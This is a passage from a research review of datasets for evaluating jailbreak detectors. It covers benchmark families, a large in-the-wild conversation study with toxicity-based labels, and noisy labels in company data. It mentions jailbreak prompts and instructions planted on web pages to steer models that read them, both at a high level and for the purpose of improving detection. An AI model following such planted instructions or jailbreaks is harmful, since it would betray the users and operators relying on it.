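To make that comparison, an evaluator needs a sample of real attacks. In July 2026, Kaur knew of no large public collection and called building one a higher priority than enlarging existing benchmarks. The gap seems to have persisted. In September 2026, Lee also found no public dataset of requests to language models labeled for hostile use, and generated an artificial one instead. In November, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluated methods for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. It took its attacks from twelve published families and used WildChat and a similar collection, ToxicChat, to represent harmless deployment prompts.

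In the published version of one of the twelve families, the prompts all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. *Beyond AUROC* therefore introduces a new version with 850 different requests. A two-sample test on the published version would have treated many copies of one request as independent attacks.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) provides the nearest public substitute for attack traffic. It combines 2.2 million conversations from six public sources, including two hacking events, and labels about 110,000 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks differed very little from normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Almost every difference was statistically significant, but only three of 36 comparisons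 reached even a small effect size, and the largest of these was for length.

The labels used by Creo and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that there is a practical ceiling on how sophisticated real attacks become. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak if software rated the user's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended. This rule would count an insult but miss a polite, carefully disguised request for dangerous instructions, so it probably leaves out the most sophisticated attacks. The researchers found that even in the data from the hacking events, most conversations were not attacks.

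Other sources cover only part of the problem. Volunteers in public competitions produce many attacks, but they target a mock system, compete for a prize, and lose nothing if they are caught. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies instructions planted on public web pages to influence language models that read them. Those attacks are real, but they reach a model through the pages it retrieves, not through users' messages.

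AI companies have the traffic, but Lee lists several reasons why they are unlikely to publish it. Publishing confirmed attacks would reveal how many had succeeded, expose the company to legal claims and show attackers which patterns its detectors recognise. A trusted outside evaluator could perhaps run the comparison on the company's own systems and publish only the result, but other researchers would be unable to check it.

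Even the companies don't know exactly which prompts are attacks. In Lee's simulated data, where the true labels are known, a detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall. It scored 0.313 when judged against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would have. The size of the gap depends on how Lee designed the simulation, but any sample of "confirmed attacks" has the same problem, because it contains only what the company's detectors and reviewers caught. An evaluation set that matches such a sample may still lack the attacks that nobody noticed.
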